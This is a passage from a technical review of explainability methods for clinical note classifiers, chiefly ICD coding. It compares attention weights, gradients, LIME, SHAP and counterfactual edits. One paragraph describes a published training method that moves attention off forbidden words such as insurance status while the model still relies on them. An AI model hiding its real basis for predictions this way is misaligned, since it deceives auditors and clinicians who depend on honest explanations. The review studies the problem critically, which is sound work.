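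Their next experiments changed the weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. They shuffled the weights among the words of a note 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the original while leaving the output almost the same. The predictions stayed essentially unchanged in a large majority of cases across all three encoders. In one MIMIC example, a very different set of weights moved the output only from 0.694 to 0.699.

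The logit depends on a weighted average of the values at each position. If every value is near 2, any set of weights that adds up to 1 gives an average near 2, so shuffling the weights barely changes it. An encoder that spreads the same information across the whole note produces roughly this pattern. The heatmap may then show strong contrasts between words, even though those contrasts have little effect on the prediction.

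In the last experiment, the replacement weights came from another model. Jain and colleagues trained a logistic regression on word counts, took the size of each word's coefficient, and passed these numbers through a softmax to make "log-odds" weights. They either put these into a finished LSTM at prediction time or trained a new LSTM with them in place. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above one who did not:

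| Task | LSTM without attention | LSTM with learned attention | Log-odds weights at prediction time | Log-odds weights in training | Logistic regression alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| readmission | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| death within a year | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| knee surgery | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| hip surgery | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
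| phenotyping | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Attention clearly improves the LSTM, but the particular weights it learned seem to matter much less. Weights from a model that ignores word order worked almost as well, even though they often differed considerably from the LSTM's own. Phenotyping is a partial exception. Swapping the weights at prediction time lowered its AUC by 0.05 and lowered a measure more sensitive to rare outcomes from 0.58 to 0.48. The surgical test sets contained only 48 and 75 patients with complications, too few for small differences to be informative.

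Jain and colleagues concluded that researchers should not in general treat attention weights as meaningful explanations of predictions from clinical notes. Their evidence supports this for LSTMs, but they did not test CAML or any transformer. Four of their five tasks also concern future events, for which a note has no single decisive sentence, whereas a note often does have one for an ICD code.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

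The clinical study applied methods from a general paper by Jain and Wallace, *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), which covered eight classification datasets and two question answering tasks. Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. They argued that if two heatmaps are equally compatible with an output, neither can be called the reason for it.

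Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to Jain and Wallace's argument from alternative weights. A model's attention weights come from components trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace detached the weights from those components and searched for a new set separately for each text. Such a search is almost bound to succeed when a text has hundreds of words and the output is a single number, and it does not show that any trained model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers one of several possible explanations, so finding another does not make it false.

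They proposed a fairer test, in which a second model learns to imitate the first model's predictions over the whole dataset while moving its attention as far away as possible. Training minimizes

(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention)

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on different attention. Two of their tasks used MIMIC-III discharge summaries. One was to detect diabetes, and the other to distinguish acute from chronic anemia.

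The second model largely succeeded on both tasks. For diabetes, its predicted probabilities differed from the original's by an average of 0.015, and both models had an F1 score of 0.775, but the distance between their attention weights averaged 0.41 on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. For anemia, the average difference in predicted probability was 0.017 and the average attention distance was 0.48. Two trained models can therefore make nearly the same predictions about the same patients while producing substantially different heatmaps.

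But when Wiegreffe and Pinter pushed the diabetes model's attention further from the original, to a distance of 0.65, its F1 fell to 0.690. Different attention was hardest to obtain for patients who had diabetes. Notes like these tend to contain only a few telling words, and a model that moves its attention off them has little else to use. This is mildly encouraging for ICD coding, where the telling words are often an explicit diagnosis.

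Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether attention weights contain real information about the words. They gave the weights to a much simpler model that handles each word in isolation. Its F1 on diabetes was 0.404 with equal weights for all words, 0.753 with weights from the original LSTM, and only 0.503 with weights from a model that imitated the LSTM. They took this as evidence that ordinary attention captures something meaningful that the alternatives lack.

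The evidence is weaker than it looks. The imitating model in that comparison was the extreme one, whose F1 had dropped to 0.690, so it no longer imitated the original well. On anemia, where the imitation remained accurate, its weights helped the simple model as much as the original's did (0.932 against 0.931). The test also measures whether the weights mark informative words, not whether the original model relied on them. Log-odds weights would probably pass it too, even though they come from a different model.

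Serrano and Smith avoided the question of alternative heatmaps by setting some of the model's own weights to zero, rescaling the rest to add up to 1 and recomputing the output, as in the last column of the invented example. Removing the item with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, which counts in attention's favor. But in 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision, even though these models typically combined ten or fewer sentences.

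Serrano and Smith removed items in order of attention weight until the model's decision changed, and they often had to go far down the list. Ranking the items by gradient often changed the decision after fewer removals. For every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking was faster in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking. In the models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith describe attention as a noisy predictor of importance, even though their test was lenient, checking only whether a weight shows the importance of the vector it multiplies, not of the original word.

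*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) presents a training method that deliberately moves attention away from a chosen set of forbidden words, although the model can still use them for its predictions. People found the resulting heatmaps more believable explanations of the output than those from Wiegreffe and Pinter's kind of adversarial training. A developer could use this method to keep a patient's insurance status out of a mortality model's heatmap while the prediction still depended on it. This does not mean that ordinary models' heatmaps leave out words in this way, but a buyer who sees only heatmaps could not tell a manipulated model from an unmanipulated one.

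The original argument that alternative weights disprove an explanation has not held up well. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that early searches for such weights exaggerated the problem. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that their adversarial training failed to produce different attention for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The training did work for classification, and ICD coding is a classification task.

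The simpler argument, that a large attention weight is not reliable evidence of a large effect, still holds. The removal experiments and the weak correlations that Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted support it, and it does not require an explanation to be unique. Under their defense, attention can still provide plausible highlights and a partial view of how the model works, but they caution researchers against treating it as the one faithful account of a prediction.

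### Reasoning read from a heatmap

Papers on ICD coding continued to present heatmaps as explanations after this dispute. In *TransICD*, Biswas, Pham and Zhang (2021) combined a small transformer with code-specific attention and showed one excerpt colored for two codes. For urinary tract infection, the darkest words were "urinary tract infection". For a coronary bypass, those words were pale and "coronary artery" was darker. From this they concluded that the model's reasoning was "highly correlated to the features that a human would have looked for".

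The picture does support the narrower claim that the weights vary sensibly with the code. It does not establish that they show the model's reasoning. Biswas and colleagues did not remove the colored words to see whether the predictions changed, and they showed only one excerpt, so readers cannot tell how typical it was. The transformer had also mixed information from across the note into each vector before the attention step.

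Their preparation of the text raises a further problem, because they removed common words and every token shorter than three characters, including "no". A note that ruled out a urinary tract infection could therefore have reached the model as "urinary tract infection". The heatmap might have looked just as good without the "no", which a human coder would certainly have looked for.

Biswas and colleagues report that the model very often confused tobacco use disorder with a history of tobacco use, and the insertion of an arterial catheter with that of a venous one. Strong highlighting on "tobacco" would look reasonable for either tobacco code, including the wrong one. Testing whether the model distinguishes the two codes as a coder would requires changing the surrounding words and observing the output.

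Feucht, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Description-based Label Attention Classifier for Explainable ICD-9 Classification*, showed similar highlights for three codes on one summary. They described the colored passages as the text that leads to each prediction, again without a removal test. In their model, the query for each code starts as a vector made from the code's official description and then changes during training. This may encourage highlights that resemble the description, which would appeal to readers in the same way as the description matching in the CAML evaluation.

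### Attention in current language models

A modern language model computes many sets of attention weights for each token. Each layer has several attention heads, which are parallel units that each compute their own weights. The models examined in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) include the small GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 sets of weights per token, and a LLaMA model with 3.2 billion parameters, which has 28 layers of 24 heads, or 672 sets. A heatmap has to show one head or an average over many, and each choice can produce a different picture.

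Many attention heads may have little to do with the subject of the text. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) cites earlier findings that some heads in BERT attend to words at fixed distances, and others follow grammatical relations. If a head always puts its weight on the preceding word, its highlights in a clinical note would reflect the position of the words, not their medical importance. The paper treats attention as a component of other explanation methods, some of which multiply it by gradients.

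Most of the 2019 evidence came from classifiers much smaller than today's models. *ICE* (2026) tested attention and gradient highlights on seven language models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek, using general English text. Its main measure is a win rate, and a score below 50% counts as "anti-faithful", meaning the highlight is actively misleading. Attention's win rate varied widely with the model and the task. For Llama-3.2, it was 86.4% on a task about how pairs of sentences relate but only 56.0% on news articles. For GPT-2, it was 70.8% on news articles and 44.0% on long film reviews.

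Of the 56 English tests that deleted words, 18 were anti-faithful, though most of those involved gradients. For three of the models, *ICE* also compared the faithfulness of highlights on the sentence-pair task with their agreement with human judgments, and found essentially no correlation (below 0.04 in size). These measurements support the view that human approval is no guide to faithfulness, which the CAML evaluation could only suggest. None of these texts were clinical notes, so the win rates may not carry over, but the variation is a reason to test each model on its own task.

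*Attention Degradation* tries to go beyond correlation by intervening in models that generate text. It shifts 16% to 24% of the attention to other tokens, confirms the shift, and then looks for the change in behavior that should follow if attention explains the output. This is a more direct test than comparing two rankings of words, because it specifies in advance what should happen if the weights matter.

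Some recent clinical work makes more careful claims about attention than *TransICD* did. *Enhancing Trustworthy Clinical Diagnosis Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2025) scores each attention head by how often its largest weight falls on words that annotators marked as relevant to the cause of the disease. It describes the result as a statistical association and does not claim that these heads cause the diagnosis. Further training then uses the annotations to guide the attention of the highest-scoring heads.

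Training attention to focus on the words that experts marked might improve the diagnoses, but it also makes the heatmap's agreement with experts partly a product of the training. That agreement is then no longer independent evidence that the model uses those words.

The way a heatmap is drawn affects how people judge it. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) used a transformer called XLNet to classify medical research documents and showed people its attention weights. The classifications were accurate, but people did not find the weights particularly helpful, and their opinions varied significantly with the style of the display. Changing the style doesn't change the model's calculation, so such ratings partly measure the design of the display.

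Outside medicine, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still defends attention as one useful explanation, for the reasons Wiegreffe and Pinter gave. Its model predicts which laws apply to a legal case and gives each sentence a weight. The researchers test these weights by removing the highest-weighted sentences and checking whether the predictions change. A coding team could run the same test on a discharge summary, removing the highest-weighted sentences first.

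## Gradient and perturbation scores for words in a note

Unlike attention weights, saliency scores measure how changes in the input affect the output. Gradient methods calculate the effect of a tiny change to each token, and perturbation methods remove words and run the model again. The methods often give different scores for the same note, sometimes because they measure different things and sometimes because one works badly on long clinical text.

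### Gradients at a single point

A neural network first converts each token into an embedding, a vector that usually has several hundred numbers. A gradient method takes the embeddings x_1 to x_N of a note and one output, such as the logit z for heart failure. The model runs forward once to compute z, and a backward pass then computes how steeply z changes with every number in every embedding:

gradient for token n = ∂z / ∂x_n

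This gradient is a vector, so the developer has to reduce it to a single score, usually by adding up its numbers or taking its length. For a gradient of (3, −3), the sum is 0 but the length is about 4.2. The length is never negative, so a word that lowers the probability of a code, such as "denies", can be highlighted as strongly as one that raises it.

A common variant, input times gradient, multiplies each number in the embedding by the matching number in the gradient before reducing the result to one score:

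score for token n = x_n · ∂z / ∂x_n

In a linear model whose inputs are 1 for a present word and 0 for an absent one, this gives each word's exact contribution to the logit.

Gradients become small when the output saturates, meaning that it has almost stopped responding to its inputs. One cause is the logistic curve that turns the logit into a probability p. The gradient of the probability is

∂p / ∂x_n = p(1 − p) · ∂z / ∂x_n

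The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, 0.105 at 0.88 and 0.01 at 0.99. Within one note and one code, the factor is the same for every word, so it doesn't change their ranking. But a fixed cutoff for highlighting would leave many confident predictions with no highlighted words. Using the gradient of the logit avoids this.

Repeated evidence causes another kind of saturation, which using the logit does not fix. The toy model for the invented heart failure note has only on/off inputs, but a smooth version can let each line fade between 0 (absent) and 1 (present):

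z = −2 + 3 × [1 − (1 − h1)(1 − h2)] + f

Here h1 and h2 are the two mentions of heart failure and f is furosemide. The formula matches the original rule when all inputs are 0 or 1. The gradient for the first mention is 3(1 − h2), which is 0 when the second mention is present. Both mentions therefore score 0, with or without multiplying by the input, and furosemide scores 1, so a highlight based on these scores would mark only the shortcut.

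### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Integrated gradients tries to avoid saturation by starting from a baseline input b, which represents missing information, and averaging the gradient along a straight line from b to the real input. In the form given by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the score is

score for token n = (x_n − b_n) × ∫ ∂z/∂x_n at b + α(x − b) dα, with α from 0 to 1

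In practice, a program averages the gradient at a few dozen points along the line. If the baseline for the toy model is an empty note, the gradient for each mention of heart failure is 3(1 − α), which falls steadily from 3 to 0, so each mention scores the average, 1.5. Furosemide still scores 1. The scores add up to 4, the difference between the logit of the full note (2) and that of the empty note (−2).

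Text has no obvious equivalent of a blank input, so developers can use vectors of zeros, padding tokens or mask tokens as the baseline. *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) uses a row of mask tokens between the usual start and end markers for ICD coding. With any of these baselines, most points on the line between the baseline and the note are mixtures of embeddings that match no real word, so the model may respond to them unpredictably.

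The baseline also determines what the scores mean. Suppose the baseline were a typical heart failure note, with both mentions of the diagnosis but no furosemide. Both mentions would score 0, because the two notes don't differ there, and furosemide would get the whole difference of 1 point. Those scores explain why the invented note scores higher than a typical heart failure note, but not why it scores higher than an empty one.

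### Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values

The simplest perturbation method, leave-one-out, removes one token at a time:

score for token n = z(full note) − z(note without token n)

Perturbing one token at a time takes one run of the model for each token, plus one for the full note. It needs no access to the model's internal calculations, so it also works on a commercial product that returns only probabilities or logits.

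LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes random groups of tokens from many copies of the note and records the output for each copy. It then fits a linear formula to the results:

z(copy) ≈ c + w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2 + … + w_N m_N

Here m_n is 1 if the copy keeps token n and 0 if it doesn't, and the fitted weight w_n is the token's score. The fit usually counts copies that resemble the original more heavily. In the toy model, if all 16 combinations of lines count equally, each mention of heart failure gets 1.5 and furosemide gets 1. As the fit concentrates on copies with at most one line missing, the score of each mention shrinks to 0. The scores therefore depend on how strongly the fit favors similar copies, a setting that a clinician would never see. The fit that counts all combinations equally also predicts a logit of 2.75 for the full note, but the true value is 2.

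SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Imagine adding the words to an empty note one at a time and recording how much each raises the logit as it arrives. A word's score is its average effect over every possible order:

score for token n = average of [z(earlier words and n) − z(earlier words)]

In the toy model, whichever mention of heart failure is added first adds 3 points and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each scores 1.5. Exact Shapley values generally require running the model on every combination of words or lines, or 16 runs for four lines and more than a billion for 30 words. KernelSHAP estimates these values by fitting a weighted linear formula to the model's outputs on a sample of combinations, much as LIME does.

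The methods give these scores in logits for the invented note:

| Method | Each mention of heart failure | Furosemide | Ejection fraction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient, or input times gradient | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| leave-one-out | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| integrated gradients from an empty note | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| LIME | 0 to 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Shapley values | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

All of these scores are correct. Leave-one-out measures the effect of removing a single line, while Shapley values divide the 4-point difference between this note and an empty one. Most of that difference comes from the diagnosis, but no single deletion would change the logit by 1.5.

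Shapley values are better for a coder who wants to know what the code is mainly based on, because leave-one-out ranks furosemide first. Leave-one-out is better for checking whether correcting one line would change the prediction. The relative sizes of the Shapley values also depend on the scale. In probabilities, they are 0.31 for each mention and 0.15 for furosemide, so a mention counts about twice as much as the drug, compared with one and a half times as much in logits.

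### Randomizing the model

A saliency method can produce a convincing highlight that depends very little on what the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues devised two checks for this and applied them to image classifiers. In the first, they replaced the trained parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the scores at each step. In the second, they trained a new model on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, then compared its scores with those of the model trained on the true labels. If the scores hardly change, they cannot explain what the original model learned.

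Plain gradients passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced essentially the same saliency map after the parameters were randomized. Input times gradient and integrated gradients had mixed results. The signs of their scores soon became unrelated to the original signs, but the outline of a bird in the photograph was still visible, and the ranking by absolute size stayed similar. Both methods multiply by the input, so the photograph remains visible in the map even when the gradients are meaningless.

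Text seems less prone to this problem. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, repeated the check on a BERT model that classified the sentiment of short film reviews. The median similarity between integrated gradients scores before and after randomization was close to zero. They attribute this to summing the values across each token's embedding, where positive and negative numbers tend to cancel. They used only about ten examples, none of them clinical. The result may not hold for methods that take the length of the vector instead of the sum, because lengths can't cancel.

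Passing the check is weak evidence that a method works, since a method that assigned random scores would pass too. But the check would catch some bad explanations, such as the snippets in the CAML evaluation that came from matching code descriptions. It is also easy to run. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) suggests shuffling the trained weights within a layer as an alternative to drawing new ones, which a coding team could do without retraining the model.

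### AttInGrad and training on expert spans

Most earlier papers on explainable ICD coding showed attention weights without comparing them with other methods. Edin and colleagues tested ten methods on a slightly modified version of PLM-ICD. They measured plausibility by comparing highlights with evidence spans, the passages experts marked as supporting each code. The spans came from MDACE, a set of 302 MIMIC-III discharge summaries, of which 61 served as the main test set. If a note mentioned a condition several times, the annotators might have marked only the first mention, so a method could lose points for highlighting a valid later one.

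Attention and gradients often made different mistakes, so the researchers combined them in a method called AttInGrad:

AttInGrad score = attention weight × length of (embedding × gradient)

Multiplying a token's attention weight by its gradient favors tokens that score high on both, so a comma with a large attention weight but a small gradient drops in the ranking.

They also tried three kinds of robustness training to make the model rely on fewer irrelevant words. The first adds a penalty for large gradients to the usual training loss. The second trains the model on embeddings with small amounts of noise chosen to cause errors. The third, token masking, hides around 90% of the input and trains the model to make nearly the same predictions from the rest. None of these requires spans marked by experts. For comparison, a span-trained model learned to match its attention weights to those spans.

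The table shows averages over ten training runs with different random starting points. F1 combines the share of highlighted tokens that lie in expert spans with the share of tokens in those spans that the method highlights. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are averages over highlights of up to 100 tokens, with each drop in probability expressed as a share of the original.

| Model | Method | F1 with expert spans (%) | Empty explanations (%) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
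|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | random scores | 0.4 | 64.7 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| standard | attention | 36.6 | 21.1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| standard | input times gradient | 31.6 | 9.5 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| standard | integrated gradients | 31.9 | 5.2 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| standard | AttInGrad | 41.5 | 3.0 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| span-trained | attention | 42.2 | 13.5 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| span-trained | input times gradient | 32.0 | 7.3 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
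| token masking | AttInGrad | 41.9 | 2.8 | 0.86 | 0.18 |

On the standard model, AttInGrad agreed best with the experts and had the highest comprehensiveness, while the gradient methods had slightly better sufficiency. Token masking with AttInGrad roughly matched the span-trained model's agreement with experts, without using any spans in training. Avoiding span training matters in practice because it would require new annotations for every new code system or version.

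Most of the improvement came from AttInGrad. Adding token masking to AttInGrad raised F1 only from 41.5 to 41.9, while results typically varied by about 3 points between runs. The gradient penalty and token masking raised the F1 of input times gradient by about 1.5 points, but the researchers could not establish that this was because the models relied on fewer irrelevant words. The robustness training had almost no effect on coding accuracy.

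Training the model on expert spans raised the F1 of attention from 36.6 to 42.2 but left that of input times gradient almost unchanged (31.6 to 32.0). Both should probably have improved if the model had started using more clinically relevant words, so the gain in plausibility is not clear evidence that the model's reasoning improved. Edin and colleagues suspect that the training mainly corrected the attention weights.

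The sufficiency of attention also got worse, from 0.29 to 0.42, but raw scores are a poor basis for comparing different models. This also weakens the researchers' claim that the token-masking model gives more faithful explanations than the span-trained model.

Attention also often gave large weights to punctuation and formatting characters, which made up 32.2% of all tokens but only 5.8% of tokens in expert spans. Setting the scores of these tokens to zero raised attention's F1 from 36.5 to 40.2, still below AttInGrad's. The researchers suggest that the encoder stores information about nearby words at these positions, and that the positions it uses vary between training runs.

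This may also explain why the F1 of attention highlights varied so much across the ten runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, compared with 1.2 for input times gradient and 3.2 for AttInGrad. Two hospitals could train the same model on the same notes and get noticeably different highlights just because of the random starting point.

Highlights were also worse for codes the model missed. On the standard model, AttInGrad's F1 was 35.7 for annotated codes the model missed, compared with 43.9 for codes it assigned correctly. A coder trying to understand a missed code would therefore get less help than these averages suggest. All the results come from one hospital and one model architecture.

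### The cost of long notes

A gradient method needs one forward pass and one backward pass for each code, and integrated gradients needs a few dozen of each. Leave-one-out needs about 2,000 forward passes for a typical MIMIC-III discharge summary, but each pass returns the probability of every code, so the passes don't have to be repeated for each code.

Edin and colleagues report that LIME and KernelSHAP take about 45 minutes per summary on an A100 GPU. At that rate, the 61 test summaries would take about 46 hours for one model and about 95 days for all 50 trained models. The team therefore tested the perturbation methods on a single model. F1 was 36.1 for LIME, 32.9 for leave-one-out and 21.5 for KernelSHAP, compared with 38.3 for attention and 39.9 for AttInGrad. KernelSHAP's low score may be due more to too small a sample than to a flaw in Shapley values, because even thousands of runs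 cover a tiny fraction of the possible word combinations.

Scoring lines or phrases instead of tokens would take less computation and could keep terms like "chronic kidney disease" together, but a highlight on a whole line does not show which word in it mattered.

### Explaining a model through a linear imitation

Another way to avoid thousands of runs per note is to build one simple model that imitates the original and then read its weights. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2022), in *Model Distillation for Faithful Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, did this for three coding models: a variant of CAML, a hierarchical attention model called HAN, and TransICD. For each code, they trained a linear formula on the original model's predicted probabilities, not on the codes that humans had assigned:

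log(original model's probability) ≈ c + sum of (word's weight × word's count)

Training takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor and requires only notes and the original model's outputs. The program explains a code by displaying the four-word passage with the highest average weight, plus a little context.

Across codes and notes, the imitations ranked probabilities in much the same order as the originals, with rank correlations of 0.79 for the CAML variant, 0.74 for HAN and 0.84 for TransICD. They were much worse at reproducing the originals' decisions to assign a code, with a micro-F1 against the original of 0.42 for the CAML variant and 0.45 for HAN. A logistic regression trained on the human-assigned codes, rather than on HAN's predictions, matched HAN's decisions slightly better than the imitation did (0.51). Agreement on decisions is more relevant than agreement on ranking because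 a coder reviews individual codes.

A formula based on word counts also cannot represent some of the rules that matter most in clinical notes. It gives "heart failure" the same weight after "history of" as after "no evidence of", so if the original model handles negation correctly, the imitation's highlights will not show it. It also counts two mentions as twice as much evidence as one, whereas one is enough for the toy model.

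The evidence on plausibility is weak. Wood-Doughty and colleagues could not repeat the physician's ratings from the CAML evaluation, so they trained a classifier to predict them, and it was right only 67.2% of the time. The classifier rated as plausible 52 of 99 snippets from the imitation of CAML and 48 from CAML itself, a difference well within the margin of error. For a major depression code, CAML's attention selected a passage mentioning a suicide attempt and depression, while the imitation selected one about a psychiatric evaluation and transfer.

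The researchers recommend checking that the imitation and the original agree on a prediction before using the imitation to explain the original. They also suggest using the linear model itself to make the predictions. Its weights would then be an exact explanation, but it codes much less accurately, with a micro-F1 of 0.33 against the human-assigned codes compared with 0.54 for the CAML variant.

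### Trivial words and broken sentences

LIME's highlights on discharge summaries often look clinically useless. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of ModernBERT on 467 MIMIC-IV summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether a patient's stay would be longer than the median. They collected LIME's ten highest-scoring tokens for each of 20 summaries. The most frequent included underscores, numbers and the words "and", "no" and "Your".

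They treat these as uninformative tokens that LIME wrongly promoted, but the model may have relied on them. The word "no" matters in a clinical note. The underscores probably mark details removed to protect privacy, and if their number varies with the length of the stay, LIME would have found a shortcut. Filtering out such tokens made the list look better, with terms such as "pain", "blood" and "cystoscopy", but it could also hide that shortcut.

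When Miok and colleagues deleted LIME's top ten tokens one by one, the model's confidence fell sharply after the first one or two deletions and changed little after the third or fourth. Deleting random tokens had a weaker and more gradual effect. LIME's highest scores therefore identified influential words, but the lower part of the list deserves little trust.

In a third demonstration, they applied LIME to an invented note about a woman with chest pain and examined 500 of the altered copies. The model gave 86 of them a probability above 0.75 for a long stay, even though some were little more than fragments. The researchers conclude that such copies distort the explanation. That is a real risk, but high probabilities for broken text don't prove it. A model that relies only on certain words would give equally high probabilities to fragments containing them, and LIME would describe that model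 well.

The paper extends its criticism to SHAP, but all three demonstrations used LIME. It also warns that LIME's random sampling can produce different scores each time, but it doesn't repeat any runs to measure how much the scores vary. It doesn't report the classifier's accuracy either, which would help show whether the odd highlights came from the method or from a poor model.

### Testing scores against a known answer

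A linear model is one of the few for which saliency scores can be compared with the truth, because its coefficients show exactly how much each word contributed. In *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, Naylor, French and colleagues (2021) trained several models to predict death in the hospital from MIMIC-III admission notes. For one patient, they compared the most important words in a logistic regression with those that SHAP and LIME selected. SHAP selected all but one of the regression's words, while LIME selected only two of them, "intubated" and the stem "unrespons".

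They also calculated infidelity, which measures how badly the scores predict changes in the output, and sensitivity, which measures how much the scores change when the text changes slightly. Their sensitivity measure, called local Lipschitz, is the largest value of

(change in the scores) / (change in the input)

over 15 altered copies of each note. To make a copy, they gave each token a 10% chance of being replaced by one of its ten nearest neighbors in meaning. Lower is better for both measures:

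| Model | Scores | Infidelity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| logistic regression | true contributions | 0.0019 | 1.84 |
| logistic regression | LIME | 0.0019 | 1.08 |
| logistic regression | SHAP | 0.0018 | 0.41 |
| BigBird | integrated gradients | 0.034 | 21.5 |
| BigBird | plain gradient | 0.064 | 32.8 |

BigBird, a transformer for long texts, predicted deaths slightly better than the logistic regression (AUC 0.836 vs. 0.811), but its explanations looked far less stable. The size of the gap in stability is hard to interpret because the two models represent text differently, so a change in the input isn't the same quantity for both.

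A more basic problem is that, in the first three rows, SHAP scored better than the true explanation on both measures, and LIME did so on sensitivity. Naylor and colleagues call the infidelity result counterintuitive, and small samples (100 notes for infidelity and 35 for sensitivity) may have contributed. But sensitivity would be a poor measure of faithfulness even with more data. A method that gave every note the same scores would have a perfect sensitivity of 0, even though a correct explanation has to change when a word the model uses is removed.

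### Scores that shift when a note is reworded

Researchers can also search for rewordings that change an explanation but not the prediction. *DARE* (Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard, 2023) describes a program that finds the words whose replacement should change the scores most. It uses a medical language model to generate substitutes that fit the context, and keeps a substitute if the predicted labels stay the same and the scores move further from the originals. In a review of an antidepressant, replacing "happier" with "anything" reversed the signs of many scores, but confidence in the predicted rating stayed at 1.0.

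The cosine similarity between the scores before and after a note is reworded is 1 for the same pattern and 0 for unrelated ones. On MIMIC-III discharge summaries, it averaged 0.70 for attention, 0.35 for plain gradients and 0.00 for integrated gradients. These figures are for the worst rewordings the program could find, not ordinary differences in how doctors write. They also combine the scores for all of a note's predicted codes, so the highlight for a single code might be more stable or less stable than these averages.

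A large shift does not prove that the scores are unfaithful. Suppose someone changes the first line of the invented note to "history of cardiac failure", a phrase that the toy model doesn't recognize. The logit stays at 2 because the impression still mentions heart failure, but the model now depends entirely on that mention, whose leave-one-out score rises from 0 to 3. The cosine between the old and new scores is 0.32 for leave-one-out and 0.74 for exact Shapley values, yet both sets of scores describe the model accurately before and after the change.

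Ivankay and colleagues tried two kinds of training to make the scores more stable. Adversarial training teaches the model to classify reworded texts correctly. On MIMIC-III, it raised the cosine for plain gradients from 0.35 to 0.44 but left integrated gradients at 0.00. The other method, FAR, adds a penalty for changes in the scores themselves:

loss = (1 − δ) × classification error + δ × change in the scores

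Here δ sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy. FAR raised the cosine for integrated gradients from 0.48 to 0.86 on drug reviews and from 0.06 to 0.65 on abstracts of cancer research. Other saliency methods also became more stable on those datasets, even though the training used only integrated gradients. The researchers report no FAR results for MIMIC-III. They note that the method needs a lot of computing power because it must store several forward and backward passes at once.

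FAR may produce a model that responds more consistently to synonyms, which would be useful in itself. But the training also rewards stable scores when the correct scores should change. In the toy example, FAR would penalize the first line's score for correctly falling when that line no longer mattered to the output.

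## Counterfactual edits to a clinical note

A counterfactual explanation is an edited copy of the note, as close to the original as possible, for which the model returns a different output. The reader compares the two versions to see which edit changed the output. A saliency score gives each word a number, but it doesn't identify an edit that would change the model's decision.

### The smallest edit that changes the output

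McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, write the task as a constrained minimization:

choose x′ to minimize d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the original text, x′ is the edited text, f is the classifier, y′ is a different output and d measures how much the text has changed. In ICD coding, the constraint would usually be that the probability of one code falls below the threshold for assigning it. A good counterfactual is valid (it changes the output), sparse (it changes few words) and realistic (it resembles text the model could plausibly receive).

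The formula does not specify how to measure d. The usual choice is to count changed words or characters, but this fits clinical text poorly. Changing an ejection fraction from 30% to 60% alters only one number, yet the note then describes a healthy heart instead of a weak one, while rewriting a paragraph of social history may not affect the clinical picture.

Adversarial examples are also small edits that change the output. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, locate the difference in the correct answer. An adversarial example leaves the correct answer as it was, so the new output is an error. A counterfactual changes the correct answer as well. The invented heart failure note shows the possible combinations, if the toy model assigns the code at a probability of 0.5 or more:

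| Both mentions of "heart failure" become | Should the code be dropped? | Toy model's probability | Kind of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "liver failure" | yes | 0.27 | counterfactual |
| "cardiac failure" | no | 0.27 | adversarial example |
| "no heart failure" | yes | 0.88 | missed reversal |
| "stable heart failure" | no | 0.88 | harmless rewording |

A program that searches only for edits that change the output would find those in the top two rows, but it could not distinguish between them because it has no information about which code is correct. It would miss the "no heart failure" edit, which exposes the toy model's worst fault.

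### How programs search for an edit

Most methods choose which words to edit, generate candidate changes, run the model on each edited note and keep the smallest edit that changes its output. They differ mainly in how they generate the candidates. Deletion is the simplest option, but it leaves unnatural gaps in the text, as do the tests that score highlights by deleting words.

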